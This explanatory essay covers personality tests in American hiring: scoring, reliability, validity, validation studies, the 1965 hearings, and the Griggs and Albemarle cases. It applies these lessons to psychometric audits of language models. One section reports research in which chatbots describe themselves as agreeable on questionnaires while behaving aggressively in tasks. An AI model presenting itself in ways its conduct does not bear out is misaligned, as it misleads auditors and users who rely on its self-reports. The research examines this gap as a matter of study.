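# What the Regulation of Personality Tests in Hiring Implies for Psychometric AI Audits

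## Personality tests, hiring decisions and AI audits

A personality inventory is a questionnaire that scores traits such as conscientiousness or extraversion. American employers have used these questionnaires to help decide whom to hire since the interwar years, and for about sixty years courts, federal agencies and psychologists have argued over when an employer may act on the results. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and some have proposed auditing models this way before release. An auditor who relied on the scores would, like an employer, be inferring future conduct from answers to a questionnaire.

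### How an inventory produces a score

Psychologists call the statements or questions on an inventory its items. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of items, includes a 50-item questionnaire with a typical design. Respondents read short phrases such as "Am always prepared", "Shirk my duties" and "Am the life of the party", and rate how well each describes them on a five-point scale from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate". Of the ten items that count towards conscientiousness, six describe a conscientious person and four describe the opposite. Items for other traits appear between them, so that respondents have to pay attention to what each phrase means.

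Under the IPIP rules, "Very Accurate" scores 5 points on an item that describes the trait and 1 point on an item that describes its opposite. The trait score is the sum of the item scores, so Conscientiousness on this form ranges from 10 to 50. Someone who moderately agrees with the six positive items and moderately disagrees with the four negative ones scores 40. Someone who ticks "Very Accurate" ten times without reading scores 34, because the reversed items cancel much of the effect of agreeing with everything.

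A score of 40 means little until someone compares it with norms, the scores of a reference group. IPIP suggests taking a sample, usually of the same sex and a similar age, and calculating its mean and standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the mean). Scores within half a standard deviation of the mean then count as average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 38 percent of people fall in that band and about 31 percent on each side of it. Whether a score counts as high, average or low therefore depends heavily on the choice of reference group. In a hypothetical example, a 40 is high in a sample with a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 6, but average in a sample with a mean of 41 and the same standard deviation.

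The 50-item form is a Big Five inventory, which measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. These are broad dimensions on which ordinary people differ, and a low score on any of them is not a symptom of anything. Another widely used form has 44 items, and University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* gives its scoring key.

The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) has a different purpose, which is to help diagnose psychiatric patients. The psychologist Starke Hathaway and the neuropsychiatrist J. C. McKinley built it at the University of Minnesota around 1940, and its scales have names such as Depression, Paranoia and Schizophrenia. Their method was unusual for the time. According to the textbook chapter *The Evolution of the MMPI, MMPI-2, and MMPI-2-RF*, they started with 504 statements and kept a statement for a scale only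 if patients with the relevant diagnosis answered it differently from other people. In the chapter's illustration, 81 percent of a comparison group marked "I am in good health most of the time" as true, against 34 percent of patients with hypochondriasis, so the item qualified. An item about frequent headaches was dropped because the gap was too small, with 4 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other marking it true.

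Hathaway and McKinley had reason to distrust their own judgment of what an item meant. The Bernreuter Personality Inventory, a popular test of the 1930s, scored answers by its author's judgment of how a neurotic person would reply. Two researchers found that 69 percent of normal respondents answered yes to "Are you critical of others?", compared with 32 percent of neurotic patients. Doncaster Humm and Guy Wadsworth, who published a temperament test for industry in 1935, found that only about one in four of their questions separated the groups it was meant to separate.

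The main reference group for the original MMPI consisted of 724 friends and relatives of patients at a Minneapolis hospital, all of them white. Clinicians convert raw scores into T scores, which have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in the reference group. On the later versions, they treat 65 or more as elevated. An elevated score on the hypochondriasis scale shows only that the person answered the items as patients with hypochondriasis did. Any further claim about the person needs separate evidence. The current edition, the MMPI-3, has 335 true-false items and a new reference group that matches census projections for 2020. The University of Minnesota's *New Release of World-Standard Psych Test for Today’s Population* lists screening candidates for public-safety jobs, diagnosis and evaluations for court cases among its uses.

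### From a score to a hiring decision

Employers usually act on test scores by setting a cut-off or ranking the applicants. With a cut-off, the employer rejects everyone below a chosen score and treats the rest as equally acceptable. An employer who ranks applicants hires from the top down, so a single point can decide who gets the job. Some testers have used a cut-off only to decide whom to examine further. The first well-known inventory, the Woodworth Personal Data Sheet of the First World War, consisted of 116 yes-or-no questions for recruits. Normal men gave about 10 troubling answers, and a psychiatrist interviewed any recruit who gave 20 or more.

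In private hiring, a vendor often interprets applicants' test answers for the employer. *Measuring the Mind* (Nevins, 2005) describes how this worked at a retail chain owned by Dayton Hudson, where applicants for security-guard jobs later sued. A consulting firm turned answers to hundreds of true-false questions into ratings on five traits and sent the company a recommendation on each applicant. A manager who receives such a recommendation may never see the questions behind it.

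Ranking puts more weight on a test than a cut-off does, since it treats every difference along the scale as meaningful. Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations, evidence that justifies a pass/fail screen may not justify ranking, and a cut-off should normally match what counts as acceptable proficiency in the workforce. The federal government's personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations after the Justice Department concluded in an opinion of June 9, 2026 that they were unlawful (OPM, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The reasoning about cut-offs and ranking is statistical and does not depend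 on the Guidelines' legal status.

Both uses assume that people with higher scores tend to do better at the job. The standard measure of this tendency is the correlation coefficient, r. To compute it, researchers express each person's test score and job rating as a number of standard deviations above or below the mean, multiply the two numbers, and average the products across the sample. The result lies between −1 and +1. At +1 the two measures rise together in a perfect straight line, at 0 they have no straight-line relation, and a negative value means high scores tend to go with low ratings.

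Real correlations between psychological measures fall well short of 1. IPIP compared scales from the California Psychological Inventory, a commercial test, with public-domain scales meant to match them, using the answers of 501 adults. The average correlation was .62, which means that a straight-line prediction from one scale accounts for about 38 percent (.62 squared) of the variation in the other. So even two questionnaires aimed at the same traits rank the same people in noticeably different orders.

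If a test correlates .20 with supervisors' ratings, the best prediction for an applicant who scores one standard deviation above the mean is a rating a fifth of a standard deviation above the mean. If both measures follow bell curves, about 56 percent of the people in the top half on the test will also be in the top half of the ratings, compared with 50 percent by chance. (With a correlation of .62, the figure would be about 71 percent.) That improvement can be worth money to a company that hires thousands of people, but it is little help in predicting how any one of them will perform. Much of the disagreement over personality tests arises because some people judge the same modest correlation by its value across many hires and others by how poorly it predicts one person's performance.

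A correlation also depends on the sample. When everyone in the sample has a similar score, r is lower than it would be in a more varied group. This often happens in hiring because an employer can observe job performance only for the people it hired.

### The spread of testing and the hearings of 1965

In the 1930s, American industrial psychologists used the first personality inventories mainly in training programmes for managers and salespeople, while labourers and line workers took intelligence or skill tests. *Building The Hive* (Hoffarth, 2018) traces how this white-collar use prepared the way for much wider use during and after the Second World War. By the mid-1960s, police forces, churches, schools and federal agencies were all testing personality. The practice outlasted the controversy that followed. Nevins cites a 2003 figure that 13 percent of American employers used personality tests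 to select staff, and puts the industry's revenue at $400 million a year.

Public criticism built up over a decade of popular books, from William H. Whyte's *The Organization Man* in 1956 to Vance Packard's *The Naked Society* in 1964. In June 1965, House and Senate subcommittees took testimony on the government's use of psychological tests. Tennis, a school official, wrote at the time in *The Congressional Hearings on Testing* that the argument kept returning to the MMPI and its items on sex, religion and family.

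*Psychological Testing and Constitutional Rights* (Creech, 1966) describes a State Department secretary with excellent reviews who applied for reassignment overseas. The department gave her a battery of tests that included 570 true-false statements, among them "I believe there is a devil and hell in after life" and "Many of my dreams are about sex matters". She refused to answer some of them, arguing that they were irrelevant to her ability to do the work. The medical division then refused her the clearance she needed for an unqualified authorisation for the posting. Creech knew of the case from the investigation, in which he served as chief counsel to the Senate subcommittee.

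In refusing, she complained that the questions were intrusive and, separately, that nobody had shown the answers to bear on the work. Senator Sam Ervin, who chaired the Senate subcommittee, called such questions "an unjustified invasion of privacy", an objection that would stand even if the answers predicted performance perfectly. On the second complaint, Creech quotes the psychologist Philip Vernon, who thought it most unlikely that MMPI score patterns meant the same thing among job applicants as in a mental hospital. Even if a test works well for the population and purpose it was designed for, that does not establish that it works for a new population or a new purpose.

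Officials mostly answered that experts accepted the tests. In one exchange, members of the subcommittee pointed out that an employee sent for testing had performance reports attesting to her emotional stability, and a State Department administrator replied that this was why he doubted there should be such reports. He was prepared to discount the record of her conduct in favour of the test that was supposed to predict it.

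The Peace Corps had a better case. Its psychologists used the MMPI to pick out trainees for closer interviews, and they argued that without it more volunteers would fail overseas for psychiatric reasons. Tennis thought the volunteers' success might validate the selection programme. It might, but the programme also included interviews and training, so their success cannot show how much the MMPI contributed. In his presidential address to the American Psychological Association, Quinn McNemar asked the profession to set up "a bureau of standards to test the tests" before legislators imposed controls.

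### Two things called an AI audit

The phrase "AI audit" now covers two activities with different subjects. In the first, the auditor examines a tool that scores job applicants, such as a program that rates CVs or recorded interviews. The software replaces the paper test, but it still measures applicants. A bias audit of such a tool extends hiring law to a new kind of selection procedure by comparing how often the tool selects members of different groups.

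In the second, the AI system is the respondent. The auditor gives a language model items like those above, adds up its ratings, and offers the trait scores as evidence about the system. This is a psychometric AI audit, the main concern here. Hiring law does not govern it, since there is no applicant and no job. But judges, regulators and psychologists worked out how to reason about a similar inference when employers made it about people, and that reasoning may carry over.

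Researchers who built such a test proposed using these tests in audits. The team, led by the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind, adapted two Big Five inventories, one of 300 items and the shorter Big Five Inventory, and gave them to 18 language models. According to Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), the team thinks its public data and code could help to audit advanced models before release. Gregory Serapio-García, the study's co-first author, warned that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable on a questionnaire and still behave aggressively in real tasks.

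Studies disagree about how often a language model's test scores match its behaviour. The Cambridge team found that scores predicted behaviour in larger models trained to follow instructions. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) found that scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality did not match what 17 models did in other tasks, and sometimes pointed in the opposite direction. Writing new test items for language models may not solve the problem, since *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a similar gap with a test designed for them.

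Even with a favourable correlation, an auditor would be worse placed than a large employer in one respect. The employer can tolerate many individual errors if the average hire improves, but an auditor typically has to reach a conclusion about one model, which its developer may then release to millions of people. The appropriate reference group is also uncertain. A model's score of 40 on conscientiousness could be high compared with American adults but ordinary compared with other models, and the scoring key doesn't show which comparison is relevant to safety.

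The evidence needed before a score of this kind may count in an audit, or in a certificate that a system meets some requirement, probably depends on how the score is used. A score that only describes how a chatbot tends to present itself needs less evidence than one used to decide whether the model needs further testing, and a score used as a cut-off for release needs much more than either.

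## Reliability and validity in professional testing standards

Psychologists who build tests have long had to decide how much evidence a score needs, and they assess reliability and validity separately. A score is reliable if the person would get the same score on taking the test again, and valid if it supports the conclusion that someone wants to draw from it.

### Reliability and the error in a score

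Test theory treats every observed score as the sum of a true score and an error. The true score is the average a person would get over endless repetitions of the test, supposing that the person neither changed nor remembered earlier answers. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores (the square of their standard deviation, SD) that comes from differences between people's true scores. At a reliability of .80, error accounts for the other 20 percent. The typical size of the error, called the standard error of measurement, follows directly:

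standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

With an SD of 10 and a reliability of .80, the standard error of measurement is 10 × √(1 − .80), or about 4.5 points. If errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of a person's scores fall within 4.5 points of their true score and 95 percent within 9. On an MMPI scale with this reliability, someone with a true score of 60 would reach the cut-off of 65 about 13 times in 100.

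Measurement error is a bigger problem when employers rank applicants, because both scores in a comparison contain error. The standard error of the difference is 4.5 × √2, or about 6.3 points. Two applicants with identical true scores would differ by more than 6 points about a third of the time, and an employer who hires from the top down would choose between them on measurement error alone.

Psychologists estimate reliability in several ways, which pick up different errors. To estimate retest reliability, they give the same people the same test twice, often weeks apart, and correlate the two sets of scores. A bad night's sleep before one sitting lowers the correlation, as it should. But real changes in personality also lower it, and memory of earlier answers raises it.

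Internal consistency can be measured in one sitting because it depends on how strongly the items correlate with one another. The usual index is Cronbach's alpha. For k items with an average correlation of r̄, its standardised form is k × r̄ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r̄). With an average correlation of .30, ten items give an alpha of .81 and twenty give .90. A developer can therefore raise alpha by adding items, even ones that only rephrase each other. Alpha also does not detect errors that affect a whole sitting. A respondent in a gloomy mood, for example, may answer every item more negatively, which makes the answers look consistent.

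Personality inventories do fairly well by these measures. Kepes and McDaniel (2015), in *The Validity of Conscientiousness Is Overestimated in the Prediction of Job Performance*, reanalysed 113 samples of workers and applicants and found scale reliabilities between .79 and .87. On a scale with an SD of 10, that means a standard error of measurement of 3.6 to 4.6 points. Reliability limits how well a score can predict anything, but it doesn't establish what the score means. For example, an employer could measure applicants' height with almost no error and learn nothing about their honesty.

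### Validity and the use of a score

The main professional guidance on testing in the United States is the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing, published jointly by the American Psychological Association (APA), the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). The 2014 edition is still current, and it has been free to read since 2021, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*. The three bodies have appointed a committee to revise it, according to AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024). At the 2026 annual meeting, AERA and NCME were still inviting comments, including on the chapter about workplace testing.

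The Standards define validity as the degree to which "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores for ...". Validity belongs to an interpretation of a score for a stated use, so the phrase "a valid test" is strictly speaking a mistake. A counsellor who uses a conscientiousness inventory to start a conversation about how a client sees himself needs evidence that the items capture his view of himself. An employer who uses the same inventory to reject applicants needs evidence that low scorers do the job less well. NISS (2015), a set of slides on the 2014 edition from the National Institute of Statistical Sciences, also states that each use needs its own validity evidence.

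In practice, validation means breaking the proposed interpretation into separate claims and checking them. The employer's case rests on at least these:

- The items reflect conscientiousness and cover enough of it. A scale about tidiness alone would leave out persistence and keeping promises.
- Other things, such as reading skill or the wish to please, do not drive the scores.
- Conscientious people do this particular job better.
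- The performance ratings used to check the prediction measure performance.

Strong evidence for one claim does not make up for missing evidence for another. Even a high correlation between test scores and ratings is usually not enough, because the ratings might be poor or the test might work only for some groups of applicants.

The Standards also divide responsibility for validation between a test's developer and its user. The developer supplies evidence for the uses it intends, and the user judges whether that evidence fits the setting. Anyone who uses a test in a way the developer never supported must validate that use. An auditor who gives a language model an inventory written for people would therefore have to supply the evidence, however well the inventory works with people.

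Some theorists object that the definition confuses what a score means with whether anyone should act on it. On their view, a thermometer reading is accurate or inaccurate whatever a doctor later does with it. Shepard (2016) defends the definition by arguing that people design tests for particular uses, so research on a test has to ask whether it is adequate for those uses. For hiring, the disagreement is mostly about vocabulary. Both camps would want an employer to have the same evidence before rejecting anyone, but they would disagree about whether all of it is evidence of validity.

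### Content, criterion and construct evidence

Older textbooks described three types of validity (content, criterion and construct) and matched them to different types of test. Shepard traces the rejection of that scheme to reforms in the 1970s. The current Standards treat validity as a single judgment that can draw on several sources of evidence, but the old labels are still useful names for the main sources.

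Content evidence concerns how well a test's content matches what the test is supposed to cover. To build a work sample test for electricians, for example, a psychologist might list the tasks of the job, ask experienced electricians to rate each task's importance and frequency, and have applicants perform a selection of the highly rated tasks. The test's link to the job is then easy to inspect. The link is much weaker for a personality inventory, because agreeing with the item "Am always prepared" is not a sample of being prepared.

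Criterion evidence relates test scores to a separately measured outcome. In what psychologists call a predictive design, a call centre could test 300 applicants, lock the scores away, hire on other grounds, and correlate the scores with supervisors' ratings a year later. A concurrent design tests current employees and collects their ratings at about the same time. This is faster and cheaper, but current employees have less reason than applicants to make a good impression because they already have the job.

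A test can appear invalid because the outcome measure is flawed. A meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Van Aarde and colleagues found that conscientiousness had negligible validity for overall job performance in South Africa. *Criterion validity of the 10 personality aspects for performance in South Africa* recounts that most of the performance ratings in those studies came from decisions about pay and promotion, which skewed them. The result may therefore reflect poor ratings, a trait that mattered less in those jobs, or both.

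Construct evidence concerns whether a test measures the quality it is named after. *The Relationship between the JobMatchTalent Test and the NEO PI-R* describes a typical study, in which researchers compared a recruitment test with an established Big Five inventory. They expected the recruitment test's Work Structure scale, which covers planning and attention to detail, to correlate with conscientiousness, and they counted a correlation of at least .30 as agreement. They also checked which pairs of scales did not correlate, since a scale that correlates with every other scale does not measure a distinct quality. The method's weakness is that both tests rely on self-report. A person who exaggerates on one will probably exaggerate on the other, and that alone would produce some agreement.

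The Standards also include evidence about how people arrive at their answers, whether the items group together as the theory predicts, and what consequences the testing has. A bad consequence counts against validity only if it comes from a fault in the measurement. Senator Ervin's privacy objection, for example, does not count against a test's validity.

### Measurement invariance

Evidence that a test measures a trait in one population may not hold in another. Psychologists often model the expected answer to an item as a starting level (the intercept) plus a slope (the loading) multiplied by the person's level on the trait. A test has measurement invariance across two populations if each item's intercept and loading are the same in both. People with the same trait level then give the same answers on average in both populations.

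Suppose a neuroticism scale includes "I often feel tired" and "I sleep badly". Nurses on permanent night shifts might rate both items a point higher than equally calm day-shift nurses. The night nurses' average total would then be two points higher with no difference in neuroticism. Comparing the averages would be misleading even if the slopes were identical, meaning that the trait affected answers in the same way in both groups.

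Researchers usually test for invariance in steps, checking whether the same items group together in both populations, then whether the loadings match, and then whether the intercepts match. Matching loadings are enough to compare how the trait relates to other things within each group. Intercepts must also match before researchers can compare the groups' averages or judge that a member of one group scores high by the other's norms. Someone who calls a language model's conscientiousness high because it exceeds the average for American adults is assuming that all three conditions hold.

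### Carrying validity over from other workplaces

A small firm cannot run a useful validation study of its own. If the true correlation is .20 and the firm has 100 employees, chance could easily produce an observed correlation anywhere from .01 to .39. Industrial psychologists once took such scatter as proof that a test's validity changed from one workplace to the next, and concluded that every employer needed a local study. Meta-analyses later showed that in some fields much of the scatter came from small samples, unreliable ratings and differences in how varied the samples were. If little scatter remains after researchers allow for these, an employer can reasonably rely on the pooled result, which is known as validity generalisation.

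The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) publishes the profession's guidance on hiring tests, the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*. The fifth edition is aligned with the 2014 Standards, and the APA approved it in 2018 as an authoritative guidelines document. SIOP accepts validity evidence from elsewhere in three forms. An employer may show that its job closely resembles one that has already been studied (transportability), break the job into components and assemble evidence for each (synthetic validity), or rely on a meta-analysis.

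Whichever route the employer takes, the borrowed studies have to resemble the new case in relevant respects, including how the test measures the trait, the type of job, the outcome, the people tested and the period. A pooled estimate from many large studies of similar jobs may well be better than a small local study, but local evidence counts for more if the jobs or the people differ markedly. Applying evidence from human employees to a language model would change the test taker, the work and the outcome all at once.

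Personality tests are harder to generalise from than tests of reasoning. Johnson and Schneider note that cognitive ability is a useful predictor of performance in all occupations, whereas the validity of personality measures depends heavily on the situation. Agreeableness, for example, might help a nurse more than a debt collector.

Both documents are professional guidance without the force of law, and nobody enforces them, although they can influence how courts judge a test. An American vendor can sell an inventory without first showing a validation study to any authority. In practice the buyer has to do the checking, and a buyer who does not ask for evidence may never find out that there is none. The Canadian Psychological Association, for instance, tells employers to work out which traits matter for the job and then ask the provider for evidence of reliability and validity.

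### What personality scores have predicted

In 1965 the psychologists Guion and Gottier reviewed studies of personality tests in hiring that two leading journals had published over twelve years. They concluded that they could not "advocate, with a clear conscience, the use of personality measures in most situations". According to *Personality and Employee Selection*, research on the subject then largely stopped for about 20 years, while personnel managers continued to believe in the tests.

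Opinion shifted in 1991, when *The Big Five Personality Dimensions and Job Performance* (Barrick and Mount, 1991) pooled earlier studies of five occupational groups: professionals, police, managers, sales staff and skilled or semi-skilled workers. Conscientiousness predicted all three outcomes (job proficiency, training success and personnel records) in every group. Extraversion predicted performance among managers and sales staff. Most other correlations were small, below .10.

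Morgeson, Campion and colleagues (2007), in *Reconsidering the Use of Personality Tests in Personnel Selection Contexts*, point out that the two influential reviews of 1991 found validities similar to those in earlier reviews. Unlike earlier reviewers, the 1991 reviewers judged the figures large enough to matter once corrected for statistical artefacts. The article reports a discussion among five former editors of the field's main journals, who concluded that published self-report tests had very low validity for predicting job performance and that employers should reconsider using them.

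One correction adjusts for error in the outcome measure. Supervisors' ratings are unreliable, which lowers the observed correlation, so researchers divide it by the square root of the ratings' reliability. With a reliability of .60, an observed correlation of .16 becomes .16 ÷ √.60, or .21. The result estimates how well the test predicts actual performance rather than one supervisor's opinion of it. Researchers do not make the same correction for error in the test when estimating what an employer will gain, because the employer has to use the test as it is.

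The second correction, for range restriction, has caused more trouble. It adjusts for the fact that scores vary less among people already hired than among applicants. Let U be the applicants' standard deviation divided by the employees' standard deviation. If the employer selected on the test itself, the corrected figure is U × r ÷ √(1 + r² × (U² − 1)).

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, argue that their field had applied this correction wrongly for decades. Researchers need data on applicants to calculate U, and generally only predictive studies have it. They had applied the average U from those studies to whole meta-analyses, in which about 80 percent of the studies were concurrent. Concurrent studies test employees who were hired by some other method, so range restriction on the new test is usually slight. Sackett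 and colleagues recommend making no correction without sound information about U.

Revised estimates, first published in 2022, put the validity of general conscientiousness scales at .21, compared with .31 in a widely cited summary from 1998. The estimates for general scales of the other four traits range from .06 to .11. Structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same planned questions, had the highest estimated validity, at .42.

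*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) rejects the recommendation as too sweeping. It cites older meta-analyses in which concurrent and predictive studies gave about the same validity, and argues that a lack of data on restriction does not show that restriction is absent. It proposes estimating the applicants' standard deviation from national workforce norms, adjusted downwards.

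The dispute matters less for personality tests than its tone suggests. Oh and colleagues themselves report that employees' standard deviations on personality traits average around 90 percent of applicants', compared with around 70 percent for cognitive tests. At 90 percent, the formula above raises .21 only to .23. The formula would give .31 only if employees varied about two-thirds as much as applicants. It assumes selection on the test itself, and other forms of restriction can call for a larger correction, but correcting for such mild restriction is unlikely to bring the figure back to .31.

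Variation between workplaces is probably the bigger problem. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the true validity of general conscientiousness scales averages .21 with an SD of .15 across settings, so the middle 80 percent of settings run from .02 to .40. An employer who reads only the average may be in a workplace where the test is nearly useless. Scales with questions specifically about behaviour at work did better, averaging .25 with almost no variation between settings.

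The estimates also depend on which studies are published. Kepes and McDaniel found an average uncorrected correlation of .16 across their 113 samples, with .19 in journal articles and .12 in other sources. Most of their adjustments for missing studies lowered the overall figure to between .12 and .14. One method gave .19, but they set it aside because it tends to overestimate when results vary this much. They conclude that the literature overstates the validity of conscientiousness by around 30 percent.

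Most of the evidence comes from people who already have the job, which is a more basic problem. Watrin, Weihrauch and Wilhelm (2022), in *The criterion-related validity of conscientiousness in personnel selection*, pooled 102 samples with 23,305 people and found an uncorrected correlation of .17 between conscientiousness and job performance. Only about 12 percent of the studies tested real applicants and measured their performance later, which is how employers use the tests. The correlation was .14 for applicants and .18 for employees, but with only ten applicant samples, chance could explain the difference.

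Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, in *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, had far more data on applicants and reached a firmer conclusion. Across personality tests, validity averaged .13 in 215 high-stakes samples and .17 in 20 low-stakes ones. Among matched studies the gap was much wider, .12 against .27. They attribute the difference to faking and recommend treating low-stakes evidence as provisional. However, *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* compared employees and applicants at two large financial institutions, with nearly 3,000 people in each, and found no significant difference in validity. Still, Loy and colleagues' 215 samples are hard to discount, and an employer screening applicants would be wise to expect validity nearer .13 than .21.

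Nobody in this dispute puts the average correlation much above .3. Zell and Lesick's *Big five personality traits and performance*, which combined more than 50 earlier meta-analyses, reports a correlation of .20 between conscientiousness and job performance. That is close to Sackett and colleagues' estimate and only slightly above the raw averages.

### What a small correlation is worth

For each of these correlations, the table below shows how many of every 100 people with above-median scores also perform above the median. The calculation assumes that scores and performance follow a bivariate normal distribution, in which each forms a bell curve and the relation between them is a straight line. The share is then ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π, where r is the correlation. At a correlation of 0, it would be 50 in 100.

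| Estimate | Correlation | Of 100 people above the median score, number above the median in performance |
|---|---|---|
| All personality tests, high-stakes settings (Loy and colleagues) | .13 | 54 |
| Conscientiousness, uncorrected (Watrin and colleagues) | .17 | 55 |
| Conscientiousness, journal articles only, uncorrected (Kepes and McDaniel) | .19 | 56 |
| Conscientiousness, general scales, corrected (Sackett and colleagues) | .21 | 57 |
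| Conscientiousness, the 1998 summary, corrected | .31 | 60 |
| Structured interviews, corrected (Sackett and colleagues) | .42 | 64 |

At a validity of .19, an employer who hires only from the top half of scorers gets 56 above-median performers in every 100 hires, six more than by hiring at random.

A selective employer gains more from the test. If a firm hires the top tenth of a large pool, its hires average 1.75 SDs above the mean on the test. Since test scores correlate .19 with performance, their expected performance is a third of an SD above the average applicant's. Suppose, for illustration, that one SD of performance is worth $10,000 a year. The gain is then about $3,300 per hire, or $3.3 million a year for 1,000 hires, while testing 10,000 applicants at $20 each would cost $200,000. On these assumptions the test pays for itself many times over, even though it mispredicts the performance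 of a great many individuals.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With a validity of .13, the gain drops to $2.3 million. If the firm has to hire nine of every ten applicants, even a validity of .19 improves average performance by less than 0.05 SD, because the test rarely changes who gets the job.

The calculation also compares testing with hiring at random, which few employers do. A firm that already interviews people needs to know how much the test adds. Sackett and colleagues calculated the best weights for combining six predictors: cognitive ability, conscientiousness, structured interviews, integrity tests, situational judgment tests (which ask what one would do in a described situation) and biodata (scored questions about a person's history). With their revised figures, conscientiousness received a weight of −.04, so an employer already using the other five would gain practically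 nothing by adding it.

A correlation of .19 is useful when a firm makes many hires from a large pool, the test is cheap, better information is too expensive to collect at that scale, and the firm can tolerate the mistakes. For a single candidate, knowing the score narrows the likely range of performance by only about 2 percent.

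## Job-relatedness and the duty to validate a test

Professional standards leave it to employers to ask for evidence of validity, but since 1971 American discrimination law has made some employers prove in court that a test is relevant to the job. This requirement is called job-relatedness. It comes from cases that Black workers and applicants brought against tests of reasoning, mechanical knowledge and verbal skill. None of the leading cases involved a personality inventory, so their implications for personality tests must be inferred from the rules they set.

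### The Motorola dispute and the testing clause

In July 1963 Leon Myart, a Black applicant for a technical job at Motorola in Illinois, took the company's short test of general ability. After a brief interview, a company representative told him Motorola would be in touch, but he heard nothing more. Two weeks after the test he complained to the state's Fair Employment Practices Commission. He said he had passed the test and Motorola had rejected him because of his race.

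The case raised two issues, whether Motorola had graded Myart honestly and whether the test was fair. Early in 1964 a hearing examiner for the commission ruled for Myart and ordered Motorola to stop using the test, because he thought it unfair to culturally disadvantaged applicants. The order alarmed employers, but the full commission later dropped it and it never took effect. The commission did find that Motorola had falsely recorded Myart's grade to avoid hiring him, but the Illinois Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Motorola, Inc. v. Illinois Fair Employment Practices Commission* (1966).

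People soon misremembered the Myart case. In a *Letter to the Editor* (1973), Motorola's lawyer objected to an account in which Black employees had to pass tests for jobs that white colleagues had got without being tested. The lawyer was not a neutral party, but he was right on this point, because Myart was an outside applicant, not an employee. The account fits a later case, Albemarle, much better.

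Congress was debating the Civil Rights Act while the Motorola case was pending. Title VII of the bill banned employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and some senators feared that a federal agency would use it to forbid tests, as the Illinois examiner had. Senator John Tower of Texas proposed an amendment to protect professionally developed ability tests. Opponents objected that his first draft would protect even a bad test if a professional had designed it. The Senate rejected that draft and then accepted a revised one.

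Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, as quoted in a footnote to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), allows an employer to act on the results of "any professionally developed ability test", provided that the test, its administration and any action on the results are not "designed, intended or used to discriminate". An employer could read this as protecting any test from a reputable publisher that every applicant had to take, but the word "used" also allowed a stricter reading, under which a test could be unlawful even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

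### Griggs and the limits of professional development

The U.S. Supreme Court faced the choice between these readings in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). Before 1965, Duke Power had kept the skilled jobs at its plant in North Carolina for white workers. As *Griggs* recounts, on July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, the company began requiring satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests, as well as a high school education, from anyone hired into a department other than Labor, the only one open to Black workers. From September, existing employees without a diploma could transfer out of Labor or Coal Handling by passing the same two tests.

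The company used the Wonderlic Personnel Test, which its publisher presented as a measure of general intelligence, and the Bennett Mechanical Comprehension Test. The pass mark for transfers was the national median, so roughly half of the reference group would have failed. The company had not seriously studied whether the scores were related to the work. A vice president testified that the company had expected the requirements to improve the overall quality of its workforce.

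Both tests were professionally prepared, and the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court nevertheless ruled unanimously for the Black employees. It held that Title VII covers the consequences of a hiring practice as well as its motive. A requirement that disproportionately excludes Black workers is unlawful unless the employer shows that it has "a manifest relationship to the employment in question". The Court also accepted the view of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the testing clause protects only tests that measure abilities needed for the particular job.

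A publisher can write clear questions, standardise the scoring and collect national norms without knowing what a coal handler does. Professional development is therefore evidence of how a test was built, but the employer is claiming that the test suits a particular job, which the publisher may never have considered. The Court wrote that a test must measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". It also had direct evidence that Duke Power could manage without the requirements, because employees hired before the company introduced them had continued to do their jobs well.

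Duke Power had no validation study, so the Court did not have to decide what a good one looks like.

### What was wrong with Albemarle's study

The employer in Albemarle did have a study. The company ran a paper mill with about 650 employees in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, and until 1964 it reserved the mill's skilled lines of work for white workers. Applicants for those lines had to score 100 on the Revised Beta Examination, a test of nonverbal intelligence, and 18 on either of two forms of the Wonderlic. The company had added the Wonderlic in 1963 and taken the cut-off of 18 from national norms without checking whether it related to the work. Few Black workers passed once they could apply for transfers. White employees already in the skilled lines did not have to take the tests to keep their jobs, and some in high-ranking positions could not have passed, including one who scored 8 on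 the Wonderlic.

Four months before the trial, Albemarle hired an industrial psychologist to validate the tests. He spent half a day at the mill and designed a concurrent study, which plant officials carried out without his supervision. They tested 105 current employees, four of whom were Black, in ten job groups. Two supervisors ranked the employees in each group without knowing their test scores, and the psychologist correlated the scores with the rankings. The Beta correlated significantly with the rankings in three groups, and at least one form of the Wonderlic did in seven. The trial judge decided that the study proved the tests were job-related.

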